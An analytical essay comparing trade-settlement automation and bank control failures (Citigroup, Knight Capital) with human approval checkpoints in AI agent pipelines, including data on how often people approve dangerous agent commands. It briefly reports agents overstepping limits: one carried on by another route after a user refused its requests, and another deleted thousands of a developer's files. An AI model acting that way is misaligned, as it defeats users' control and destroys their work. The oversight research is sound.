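# Straight-through processing and the removal of human checkpoints from AI agent pipelines

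## Trade processing, agent pipelines and the people removed from them

Straight-through processing (STP) is the practice of carrying a financial transaction from entry to completion with no manual step. Securities firms began working towards it when trades still travelled on paper and clerks read, retyped and telephoned at nearly every stage. Today a US share trade between large institutions can pass from the exchange to final payment without anyone looking at it. Companies that run AI agents, meaning AI models that choose and carry out actions through software tools, now face a similar choice. When one agent acts on another's output, the company has to decide whether a person reads that output first. The financial industry replaced its human checks with automatic limits, comparisons of records and trading halts, often after an expensive failure. Whether such controls would work on agents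 depends partly on what the people they replaced used to do, which is easiest to see by following a single trade.

### One trade, from order to settlement

Suppose a pension fund manager wants to buy 50,000 shares in a listed company. For most of the twentieth century, the manager would telephone a broker, and the person who answered wrote out a ticket and could ask whether the client really meant 50,000. People on an exchange floor then executed the order by finding sellers at an acceptable price, and each side noted down what it had agreed. Now software typically splits the manager's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and sends them to exchanges, whose computers match them with sell orders in a fraction of a second.

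At this point the two sides have agreed on the trade, but no shares or money have moved. The manager tells the broker how to divide the purchase among its funds, a step called allocation. The broker sends back a confirmation listing the security, quantity, price, fees and settlement terms. The manager, or the custodian bank that holds the fund's securities, then affirms that the details are right. These terms are used in the *Central Matching Service Provider (“CMSP”) Annual Report* for 2025 from the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which runs the central systems for settling US share trades. Clerks at both firms once made this comparison by eye, checking a fax against their own ticket. It was a fairly strong check, because two people with different employers and separate records had to agree before anything moved.

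The next step is clearing, in which a clearing house works out what each firm owes and commonly steps in between buyer and seller, so that if one collapses, the other is not left with nothing. Settlement is the final exchange of shares for money. *Basics of Efficiency and STP in Securities Processing*, an older industry primer from The Global Treasurer, describes this exchange as "delivery versus payment", where neither side hands over its part without receiving the other's. Custodians' staff used to key in the settlement instructions, often under a maker-checker rule, which requires one person to enter a transaction and another to approve it.

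Staff also phoned to verify account details before releasing cash. DTCC now stores more than 17 million standing settlement instructions, which are account details that a firm files once and reuses. It reports that its growing number of cash instructions "has removed the need for call backs" and so reduced fraud. That may well be right, but a wrong entry in a shared database can misdirect every trade that uses it, not just the one that a careless phone call would have affected.

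### What the STP rate measures

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2023) uses the term straight-through processing (STP) for automation of "the entire trade process from trade execution through settlement without manual intervention". A textbook chapter, O'Reilly's *Straight-Through-Processing*, sets out working rules for it. Staff enter each transaction only once. Automated interfaces carry it between systems, within the firm and between firms, and each stage begins only after the previous one has finished successfully. People still handle exceptions, which are transactions that fail an automatic test. Under the chapter's rules, skilled staff should receive each exception in a form they can deal with quickly.

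The STP rate is the share of all transactions that complete with no manual step, and it falls quickly as stages multiply. If stage *i* would pass a fraction *p*ᵢ of all trades, and trouble at one stage does not predict trouble at another, the rate for the whole chain is the product:

STP rate = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If each of five stages passes 98% of trades untouched, about 904 out of 1,000 trades clear all five (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904) and the other 96 go to the exceptions desk. With ten such stages, only 817 clear. A firm that wants 98% of its trades to clear all five stages needs each stage to pass about 99.6%. These calculations assume failures at different stages are independent, but the same badly documented account may trip several tests, so the true rate for five stages can be higher than 90.4%, up to a ceiling of 98%. A high rate doesn't show that the trades were correct, and a firm can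 raise its rate by loosening a test.

Much of the work of raising the rate has gone into improving the data. The Global Treasurer blamed slow progress on missing identifiers: securities had a standard international number, but custody accounts had no common form of address, and systems matched trades by looking for enough similarities across several fields, which risked confusing similar deals. Some gaps remain. Since 6 December 2025, DTCC has warned clients who leave the place of settlement blank on a trade, and it scheduled outright rejection for September 2026. At the end of 2025, only 55% of clients were filling in that field every time.

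### From a week to a day

Paper settlement took seven days, according to DTCC's *Trade Processing Solutions*. By the early 1990s, US trades usually settled five business days after the trade date (T+5). The SEC adopted a three-day standard in 1993, cut it to two days in 2017, and in 2023 adopted the one-day standard (T+1) that took effect on 28 May 2024. It reasoned that a shorter wait protects investors and reduces risk, because either side may default before settlement, and it cited the volatile markets of 2020 and 2021.

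These rules leave less time for a person to check a trade, though none of them forbids it. Under a two-day cycle, a clerk who found a wrong quantity the next morning could call the broker and still settle on schedule. Under T+1, the cut-off for affirming a trade is 9 p.m. Eastern time on the trade date. DTCC reports that about 72% of block trades (bulk orders that managers later divide among funds) reach its matching system between 4 p.m. and 7 p.m., so most of the comparing has to be done in two to five hours. A companion rule, 15c6-2, requires broker-dealers to have written agreements or policies aimed at completing allocation, confirmation and affirmation by the end of the trade date.

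The SEC also made a rule for central matching service providers, which electronically connect the broker, the investor and the custodian so that they can agree on a trade's details. Rule 17Ad-27 requires these providers to maintain and enforce policies "reasonably designed" to facilitate STP, and to file a public annual report with data on their progress and their plans for the coming year. The rule sets no target STP rate. The SEC considered a version that would have required certain outcomes but did not adopt it. In April 2026 the SEC sought comments on the reporting requirement as it applies to matching services exempt from registration as clearing agencies.

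These filings are the best public evidence of how far the automation has gone. In 2025, firms affirmed an average of nearly 96% of trades by the 9 p.m. cut-off, and 95.60% in December. The averages differ widely by route.

| Route | Affirmed by 9 p.m. on trade date, 2025 average |
|---|---|
| Automatic, as soon as the central system matches the trade | 99.55% |
| Through prime brokers, who service hedge funds (about 60% of volume) | 98.65% |
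| Automatic, by comparing the manager's allocation with the broker's confirmation | 96.41% |
| All bilateral trades, automatic and manual | about 91% |
| Manual affirmation | about 89% |

The ten-point gap between the fastest automatic route and the manual one overstates what automation does by itself. DTCC notes that the bilateral trades include more non-US custodians and investment managers who have not adopted automatic affirmation, and these firms might be slower for other reasons, such as time zones. Manual affirmation also improved by about five points in a year, with people still doing the work. The 96% figure is not an STP rate, because it includes trades that somebody affirms by hand, even at 8:55 p.m. Manual entry has nearly disappeared, however, with people typing in under 0.02% of the allocations and under 0.15% of the confirmations sent to the matching system.

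The stronger argument for removing people is volume. On 7 April 2025, in a turbulent market, DTCC's affirmation service processed more than 5.8 million transactions, compared with a daily average of 2.5 million the year before, and reported no disruption. A clerical department staffed for an average day could not have done that.

There is less evidence on settlement fails, which are trades that do not settle on the due date. DTCC, which sells the automation, reports that fail rates "remained in line with those in a T+2 environment" but gives no figures. If so, halving the time available for corrections did no visible harm, which supports using automatic checks at this stage. DTCC also says that some manual processes will remain by design, either because clients need them or because removing them would cost more than it is worth.

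The European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland are also preparing to move to one-day settlement in October 2027. In July 2026 DTCC found high same-day matching rates across the ten largest European markets, which suggests that many firms there are close to ready. However, one of its specialists called settlement instructions the most overlooked risk, because a one-day cycle leaves little time to correct mistakes in them.

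### Settlement errors and order errors

Financial firms automated settlement and order entry separately, and the two fail in different ways. Automated settlement usually fails because of a missing field, an outdated account number or a late affirmation. The trade then settles late or goes to the exceptions desk, but both sides still know what they agreed. The cost can be large, but people have some time to limit it.

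Faulty order-entry software ruined Knight Capital, a US broker, on 1 August 2012. The writer meelod recounts in *Useful Is Not Governable* how its order router lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The flash crash of 2010, in which automated traders reacted to one another and liquidity disappeared, was also a trading failure. So was Nasdaq's mishandling of Facebook's stock market debut in 2012, although the fault there lay in the exchange's own system, not in customers' orders.

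The settlement chain could not have prevented Knight's losses. The unwanted trades were real trades with real counterparties, so the details on each side matched, and a settlement system with a perfect STP rate would have delivered the shares on time. The clerk who compared two confirmations checked whether the records matched, which a computer does better, but the person who took an order by telephone could ask whether it made sense. Firms replaced that second check with pre-trade controls, which are automatic tests of things like size and price that an order must pass before it reaches the market. These controls catch only the senseless orders that someone thought to write a rule against.

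### Agent pipelines in the same terms

An agent pipeline is a series of agents in which each works on the output of an earlier one. A handoff occurs when one agent passes its output to the next. An agent makes a tool call when it asks other software to do something, such as send a payment or change a file. An approval step is a checkpoint, where work waits until a person has reviewed it. IBM's *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a vendor's paper on managing the risks of agents at banks, distinguishes task agents from orchestration agents, which direct other agents.

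The pension fund's trade would fail to match if the broker's confirmation showed 5,000 shares. A bank could hand this exception to an agent pipeline. One agent reads the broker's emails, a second compares them with the order record and concludes that the broker dropped a zero, and a third drafts a corrected instruction and submits it to the custodian through a tool call. The bank can place a checkpoint before the submission, after each handoff, or nowhere. The pipeline's own STP rate is the share of cases it completes without approval.

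If five automated settlement stages are each 98% clean, about a tenth of the trades stop and go to a person. Five agents that are each right 98% of the time also produce mistakes in about a tenth of cases, but those cases continue through the pipeline unless a test at a handoff happens to catch the error. Software can easily detect a blank field, but a fluent paragraph that reaches the wrong conclusion about a missing zero looks much like one that reaches the right conclusion. The textbook rule that no stage should begin until the last has finished successfully also gives less protection, because the next agent can check that the earlier one finished but has no simple way to check that its output is correct.

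Finance firms have widely adopted agents but, by most accounts, use them cautiously. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules* reports a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which found that 52% of finance firms already use agentic AI and that many of the applications are in lower-risk areas. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, similarly said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for operational tasks such as research (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). Neither account shows how many human checkpoints firms have removed, since a firm that runs one agent and approves its every step counts as a user.

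The back office seems a natural next place to use agents, because trade accounting (posting each trade to a firm's books) and reconciliation (comparing two separately kept records) are repetitive and have answers that someone can check. Published error rates for agents doing these jobs at banks are hard to find, as are figures for the share of their work that nobody reviews. Firms have instead published material about their methods. Optiver's *Engineering the Agentic SDLC* describes how the trading firm used agents to build its software connections to exchanges while keeping people for architectural review, risk decisions and unfamiliar work. The first practice JPMorgan Chase suggested in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, was that a firm should be able to attribute each action to the agent that took it.

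Traders interviewed by St. Clair (2026) in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* still expect people to stay in trading, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. But the technical barrier is already low. In 2026 the US broker TradeStation released a platform that lets AI agents connect to it directly. WatersTechnology's *Stopgaps and fail-safes* points out that an agent which invents a share price or an order could lose a client's money. Retail payments are at an earlier stage. Breeden observed that agents there have mainly recommended purchases while people carried them out, and that technology firms, payment systems and merchants are working to automate that last step.

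### Borrowing trading controls for agents

Phil Venables has explicitly compared AI agents with algorithmic trading. He was chief information security officer at Goldman Sachs for 17 years and later at Google Cloud, and is now a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in security companies, so he has some commercial interest in the subject. In an interview for Curiouser & Curiouser's *The Former Google Cloud CISO's Take on AI*, he said that agents are non-deterministic and may not always give the right answer when asked the same question ten times, which makes them too unreliable for payments and health transactions on their own. He proposes surrounding the agent with deterministic controls outside the model that enforce the firm's policies, as banks do in high-frequency trading, where independent checks detect when an algorithm is going wrong and block it. He would build these controls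 into the payments gateway or the stock-ordering system itself, arguing that organisations have never relied on their human staff always behaving correctly either.

This argument is sound about where to put a control but weaker about what the control can detect. A gateway that refuses every payment above a limit will still let through a plausible amount paid to the wrong supplier. Venables seems aware of the difficulty. On the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in 2026, he said that a small amount of critical code, such as the software that signs a bank's trillion-dollar payments, will probably always need human review. For the rest, he said, agents could usefully check other agents if they are independent enough. He also predicted an "agentic flash crash" within about 12 months, in which a vast number of agents would rush to a business whose own agent had offered a cheap deal by mistake. Although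 he asks for determinism, he conceded that when many agents interact, no one can really control the resulting system, only nudge it.

*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggested registering the digital wallets that agents control, capping the value they can move and escalating unusual transactions. Authorities could relax these restrictions later if the fears proved overstated. Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models, and judged that keeping a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". In *AI's Next Flash Crash?* (2026), Dempster urged brokers to change their controls before the market forces them to. Dempster is a director at TradeStation, which is opening its own platform to agents.

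meelod sets out the doubts most fully, while still defending a limited use of the comparison. A trading algorithm sends and cancels orders, so a position limit has a clear meaning, whereas an agent may write code, send emails and search documents in the same hour, and no single quantity captures all of that. Trading systems also have fairly legible outputs, while an agent can use its tools correctly in pursuit of the wrong goal and then explain itself plausibly. And an agent can change after its operator has approved it, because a vendor updates the model or someone connects a new tool. The hardest objection concerns measurement. Markets produce a price every instant and failures show up in dollars, but a biased hiring screen or a misleading medical summary may do its harm slowly, with no price band to trip.

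The measurement objection is weaker in a bank's back office than almost anywhere else. An agent there usually ends its work with a payment, a ledger entry or a settlement instruction, and the bank can count each of these, cap it and compare it with someone else's record. The bank can't check the reasoning behind the entry in the same way, and in the example of the missing zero, a person would have had to check that reasoning.

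## What human checkpoints caught and what they missed

A person asked to approve that corrected instruction might have noticed the mistake or clicked through without reading. Banks have long experience of such approvals, but little of it is public, because the errors that reviewers stop rarely become known outside the bank. Failures are easier to study, including three at Citigroup between 2020 and 2024. Each time, the people responsible for approving a transaction let an enormous mistake through. In two of the cases, someone looking at a different record found the mistake within two hours.

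### A $58 million order entered as $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. A tool for building such a basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly into the desk's order system. That system had one box for the basket's value in dollars and another for a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

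Two UK regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) agree on nearly every step of what followed.

Before sending the order, the trader checked one field, which normally shows a basket's value. The software calculates this value by multiplying the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down that morning and the software used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the true total.

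At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 of them as hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest as soft blocks. The trader could have cancelled everything, but overrode the soft warnings without scrolling down. A soft warning at the bottom of the list should have given the basket's total value, but because of the missing price it showed only that the value could not be found. The hard blocks removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. A second pop-up then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked OK.

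Bad design explains the first click better than the second, since the second pop-up was short and gave the correct figure, but habit may explain both. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader said that the warning pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. That year, Citigroup's internal auditors also found that managers in the region were not monitoring whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks. The trader was also checking their own work, because no second person had to approve the order.

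Citigroup had other people watching. The electronic trading system accepted 284 of the orders, worth $189 billion, and began selling in small pieces scheduled across the day. Within six seconds it had raised 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The desk that normally monitored these alerts was on scheduled leave, and one of its posts had been vacant for a year. Eight minutes before the alerts, it had handed the job to a desk that usually handled external clients' orders, and that desk did not escalate any of them. As share prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions about the fall. They looked for the cause by telephoning other trading desks and reading newswires, although it was shown on their own monitoring screen.

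Another team, which watched for disorderly markets, emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. It got no reply and followed up four hours later. The team's software had filtered out most of the alerts, but the FCA and PRA notices are inconsistent about which ones. In its summary, the FCA says the filter removed all but eight of the "information alerts", its term for the 284 large-order warnings, but later it says the filter removed all but eight of the alerts about suspended orders. The PRA says in its summary that the filter removed 226 of 234 suspension alerts, although it repeats the FCA's first wording in an annex. The figure of 226 favours suspension alerts, because removing all but eight of the large-order warnings would have hidden 276. If so, the team lost the more serious alerts, since each suspension meant that an automatic control had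 already stopped an order.

Those automatic controls suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion, but the selling went on until the trader stopped it. At 09:07 the trader opened a separate system showing the desk's risk positions, to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. They expected a long position (a holding that gains when prices rise) of just over $1 billion and found a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, they cancelled the order at 09:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and a broad index of European shares had fallen just over 4%. The firm lost $48 million. Both regulators fined it and noted that a hard block on the basket's total value, which the New York desk had used since 2013, would have stopped the whole order.

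The same trader missed the error at 08:56 and caught it at 09:07. Before sending the order, they had compared the number they had in mind with a field that only repeated what they had typed. At 09:07 they compared what they expected with a record built from executed trades, and the mismatch was obvious.

### Errors that passed two or three people

A maker-checker rule is meant to prevent this kind of slip. Citibank, the group's banking arm, had a stricter version in place on 11 August 2020, with two supervisors verifying one employee's work. The bank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and was due to pass on $7.8 million of interest to the lenders. Judge Park's concurring opinion in the appeal, *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022), describes what happened. Citibank's payment software required staff to process the whole loan as if Revlon were repaying it, and to divert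 the principal into an internal account so that it never left the bank. Diverting the principal required ticking three boxes, labelled "FRONT", "FUND" and "PRINCIPAL". An employee of a contractor in India ticked only the last and neither supervisor noticed, so Citibank wired out nearly $900 million of its own money.

The statements sent to the lenders showed only the interest, while the wires were more than 100 times larger. Anyone who had compared the two before releasing the money would have seen the problem. Citibank began asking for the money back the next afternoon. According to the law firm Choate (2022), some lenders agreed to return about $385 million, but others, who had received more than $500 million, refused. Citibank lost at trial but won on appeal in September 2022.

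The largest of the three errors did the least harm. According to *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times, a sanctions filter stopped four small payments to a customer's account in Brazil in March 2024. Staff cleared the payments, but they remained stuck, and the bank's technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field was pre-filled with 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second official, assigned to check the entry, also missed the error. About 90 minutes after the $81 trillion reached the customer's account, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's own balances, and the bank reversed the entry several hours later. No money left Citigroup, which said its other controls would have stopped it anyway.

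Citigroup concluded that it should keep replacing manual processes with automatic ones. That is a reasonable response to a screen full of zeros, but staff were using that screen only because the automatic route had failed. People working around a broken automated system may be using tools they hardly know.

Both payments show how little protection a second or third approver can add. Suppose each reviewer misses one error in ten. If their mistakes were independent, two reviewers would both miss only one error in a hundred, and three would all miss one in a thousand. But if they all misunderstand the same label, or each assumes that a colleague has checked properly, the extra reviewers add almost nothing. The employee who caught the $81 trillion error was reading different figures from the two who missed it.

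None of this gives a failure rate for human approval. The Irish Times reported that Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before, according to an internal count. A near miss is a wrong payment that the bank recovers. Former regulators and risk managers called that number unusual, but banks don't have to report near misses, so nobody can compare Citigroup with its competitors. There is also no public count of the wrong amounts that a second approver sent back.

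### What people do when an agent asks permission

Reviews of AI agents are easier to measure, because the software can record each request and each answer. Most of the evidence comes from programmers using Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to require a person to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the figure doesn't prove that users were careless.

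To test how closely people check permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, which uses a model to review each tool call before it runs, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

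In this experiment, having the testers review commands as well as the automatic check would have added very little. They refused only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check let through, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A reviewer who saw only a handful of requests might do better than one who had been clicking through them for an hour.

The 13.6% may be too low for real work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command did damage. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automatic check the default. In its data from real use, serious unrequested harm was also less common in automatically checked sessions (2.4%) than in manually approved ones (6.3%). But all of those sessions came from a pool that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, and users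 had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The testers' lack of personal stake is less likely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because it would have affected them from the first request.

Even a careful user may learn little from an approval request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched approval requests off, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the user saw a request that did not reveal what the command would do. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Citigroup's trader faced both problems, because there were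 711 warnings and the one that mattered was missing its number.

Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, had turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. They could not tell whether it had stayed within the limit they had tried to set. The study also cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because people may approve out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving.

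### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users (a turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages).

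Anthropic's explanation for this is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but an interruption is weak evidence of oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption also comes after the agent has started. That may be soon enough for a programmer, who can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but it would have been too late for the bank acting for Revlon's lenders, which began asking for its money back a day after sending it.

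The same study looked at tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people are least involved where mistakes may be hardest to spot. These figures come from one company, which used its own model to classify the calls, and they don't include any later review by customers.

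Programmers who carefully review an agent's finished code may still miss actions it took along the way, such as opening a file of passwords, because those actions may leave no mark on the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) treats reviewing code and reviewing actions as separate tasks, and notes that there is little evidence on whether people who are careful about one are careful about the other.

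### Automation bias

Besides fatigue, part of the explanation is that people tend to accept a machine's answer too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the two usual types of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when someone approves an agent's faulty payment. An error of omission occurs when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The Citigroup team whose software hid the suspension alerts made something close to an error of omission.

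The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work or when they already viewed AI favourably. Most approval screens also make disagreeing harder, since a reviewer can approve with one click but has to investigate before disagreeing.

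The size of the effect varies widely between experiments. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI system's estimate. Across 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times. In 29 cases the switch corrected a mistake, and in 38 (about 7% of all assessments) it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% understates how often bad advice misleads experts, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right.

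People can also err by rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias rates of 9.0% and 3.9% in its two samples. In both, people rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. An approver with that tendency would hold up good transactions more often than they let bad ones through, a problem that is easy to overlook when studying disasters.

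Studies of automation bias probably disagree partly because their participants differ. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The bias was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their real jobs, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. This is another reason to be careful with the results from Anthropic's paid testers. Still, the trader and the payment supervisors at Citigroup were doing their real jobs, with a lot at stake.

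### Whether the approvals are worth keeping

The argument for dropping routine approvals is that they use up attention and achieve very little. They can also do harm if managers, or the next person in the chain, rely on them as a safeguard. Users who tire of them tend to remove protection altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. An automatic check that catches most dangerous commands would be an improvement for those users, even if it were worse than an ideal human reviewer. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agreed that asking people to click OK every few steps would not produce safe behaviour, but he pointed out that the automatic check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

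That remainder is one reason to keep people involved, at least where an error would be serious. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its software returns to manual approval if the automatic check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. People are also more willing to object when asked a question they are well placed to judge. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work, against 3% of individual permission requests. Some users surely rejected a plan because they had changed their minds, not because it was dangerous, but the rejections do show that users were reading the plans.

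The number of approvals that need careful attention may be small. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person who reviewed only those would see eight requests per thousand actions, but identifying them reliably is a separate problem.

Asking reviewers better questions could also help. The FCA argued that well-designed pop-ups give traders a chance to pause and reflect. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that people rely less on a machine's answer if they have to decide before seeing it. Explanations are a less dependable remedy, and can increase over-reliance unless they make the answer easy to check. For the pension fund's missing zero, a bank could have the reviewer look up the original order and type in the quantity before the agent's version appears. That would take longer than clicking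 OK, but the reviewer would be comparing two records, as the clerks once did with their faxes and tickets.

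## Knight Capital and the control of software changes

A reviewer needs time to compare two records. Knight Capital's order router was completing about 1,500 trades a second when it failed on 1 August 2012, and no person approved any of them. Knight's best chances to prevent the loss came earlier, when it installed new software on the router and when the first error messages went out. Regulators now have detailed rules on how firms test and release trading software. Such rules are harder to apply to an AI agent, because its behaviour can change when someone edits a sentence in its instructions.

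### Old code on the eighth server

The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the failure in detail. Knight's router received parent orders from the rest of the firm's trading platform and sent child orders to exchanges and other venues. The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a programme for retail investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

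While Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order, and the router stopped sending child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move. Without the counter, it would keep sending child orders indefinitely if it were switched on again.

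The 2012 code also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker that had once switched on Power Peg. A "yes" would now mean that the order belonged to the new programme. This was safe only if Knight removed Power Peg from every server. From 27 July, technicians copied the new code to a few servers at a time over several days, but one technician missed the last of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. On the eighth server, a "yes" would still switch on Power Peg.

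Firms release software in stages so that they can catch a fault while its effects are still small. Knight's staged release could not expose faults this early, apparently because orders for the new programme only began arriving on 1 August, when all the servers were already in use.

### Ninety-seven emails and a rollback

At about 8:01 that morning, as the router handled some early orders, an internal system began sending a group of staff emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Anyone who had understood the first one would have had almost an hour and a half to fix the eighth server before the market opened.

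When trading opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it did not pass this to the router. In 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced more than 4 million executions (completed trades), or nearly 19,000 per order. Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks and was left with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 of them and unwanted short positions of about $3.15 billion in the other 74.

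Senior staff saw positions building up at the open in an account that held trades the systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. It also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from, and their monitoring screen lagged when volume was high. Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system, and they looked for the problem while the router kept trading.

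In one attempted fix, Knight rolled the software back to its previous version by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too. Many engineers would have tried the same thing after a bad release, but a rollback helps only if the previous version is safe, and Knight's had been broken since 2005.

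The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. That is probably right, although the second approvers at Citigroup were also double-checks. Software that compared the files on all eight servers and reported any server that differed would be more dependable.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. In the SEC (2013) announcement, Daniel Hawke, who led the agency's market abuse unit, said that brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned. Knight already had reason to ask this after October 2011, when one of its desks lost nearly $7.5 million because it kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test to generate live quotes on Monday morning. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

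### Rate, size and time to stop

Four million executions in 2,700 seconds is about 1,500 a second. Knight's eventual loss of $460 million comes to about $10 million for each minute that the router ran. A simple bound shows what determined the size of the damage:

exposure ≤ rate × size × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

The rate is the maximum number of actions the system can take per second, and the size is the maximum amount one action can put at risk. Knight's long and short positions added up to $6.65 billion, or about $1,660 per execution. Over the actual 2,700 seconds, the formula just returns that total, but it can also estimate what would have happened if one of the numbers had been different. If Knight had stopped the router after one minute, its positions would have been about $148 million and its loss perhaps $10 million. At the average rate, the account with the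 $2 million limit would have exceeded it in under a second. If a person had needed one minute to notice the problem and stop the router, Knight would have had to slow the router to about 20 executions a second to stay within that limit.

Faster diagnosis helps, but not enough at these speeds. Amazon engineers now use an agent to investigate alarms on the service behind Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at about 2:30 a.m. that the agent diagnosed in 13 minutes and 35 seconds, leaving the on-call engineer to decide what to do. That is quick for a computer service, but at Knight's average rate of loss, the same delay would have cost about $139 million.

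The bound is a simplification. Knight's figures are averages, so they give an estimate rather than a true maximum, and the rate may well have risen after the rollback. Exposure also differs from loss. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, but selling a larger position quickly usually moves the price further against the seller, so the loss can grow faster than the exposure. Knight also remained exposed after the router was stopped, because it still held the shares.

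For agents, the biggest difficulty is how much a single action can do. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Claude Code allegedly wiped out a developer's work. The formula fits this case fairly well, since the agent deleted about 466 files a second and more were lost with each second of delay. But an agent can also delete an entire database with one command. The rate and the reaction time then hardly matter, and the operator can reduce the exposure only by limiting what one command can do or by delaying its effect.

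### Rules on testing and release

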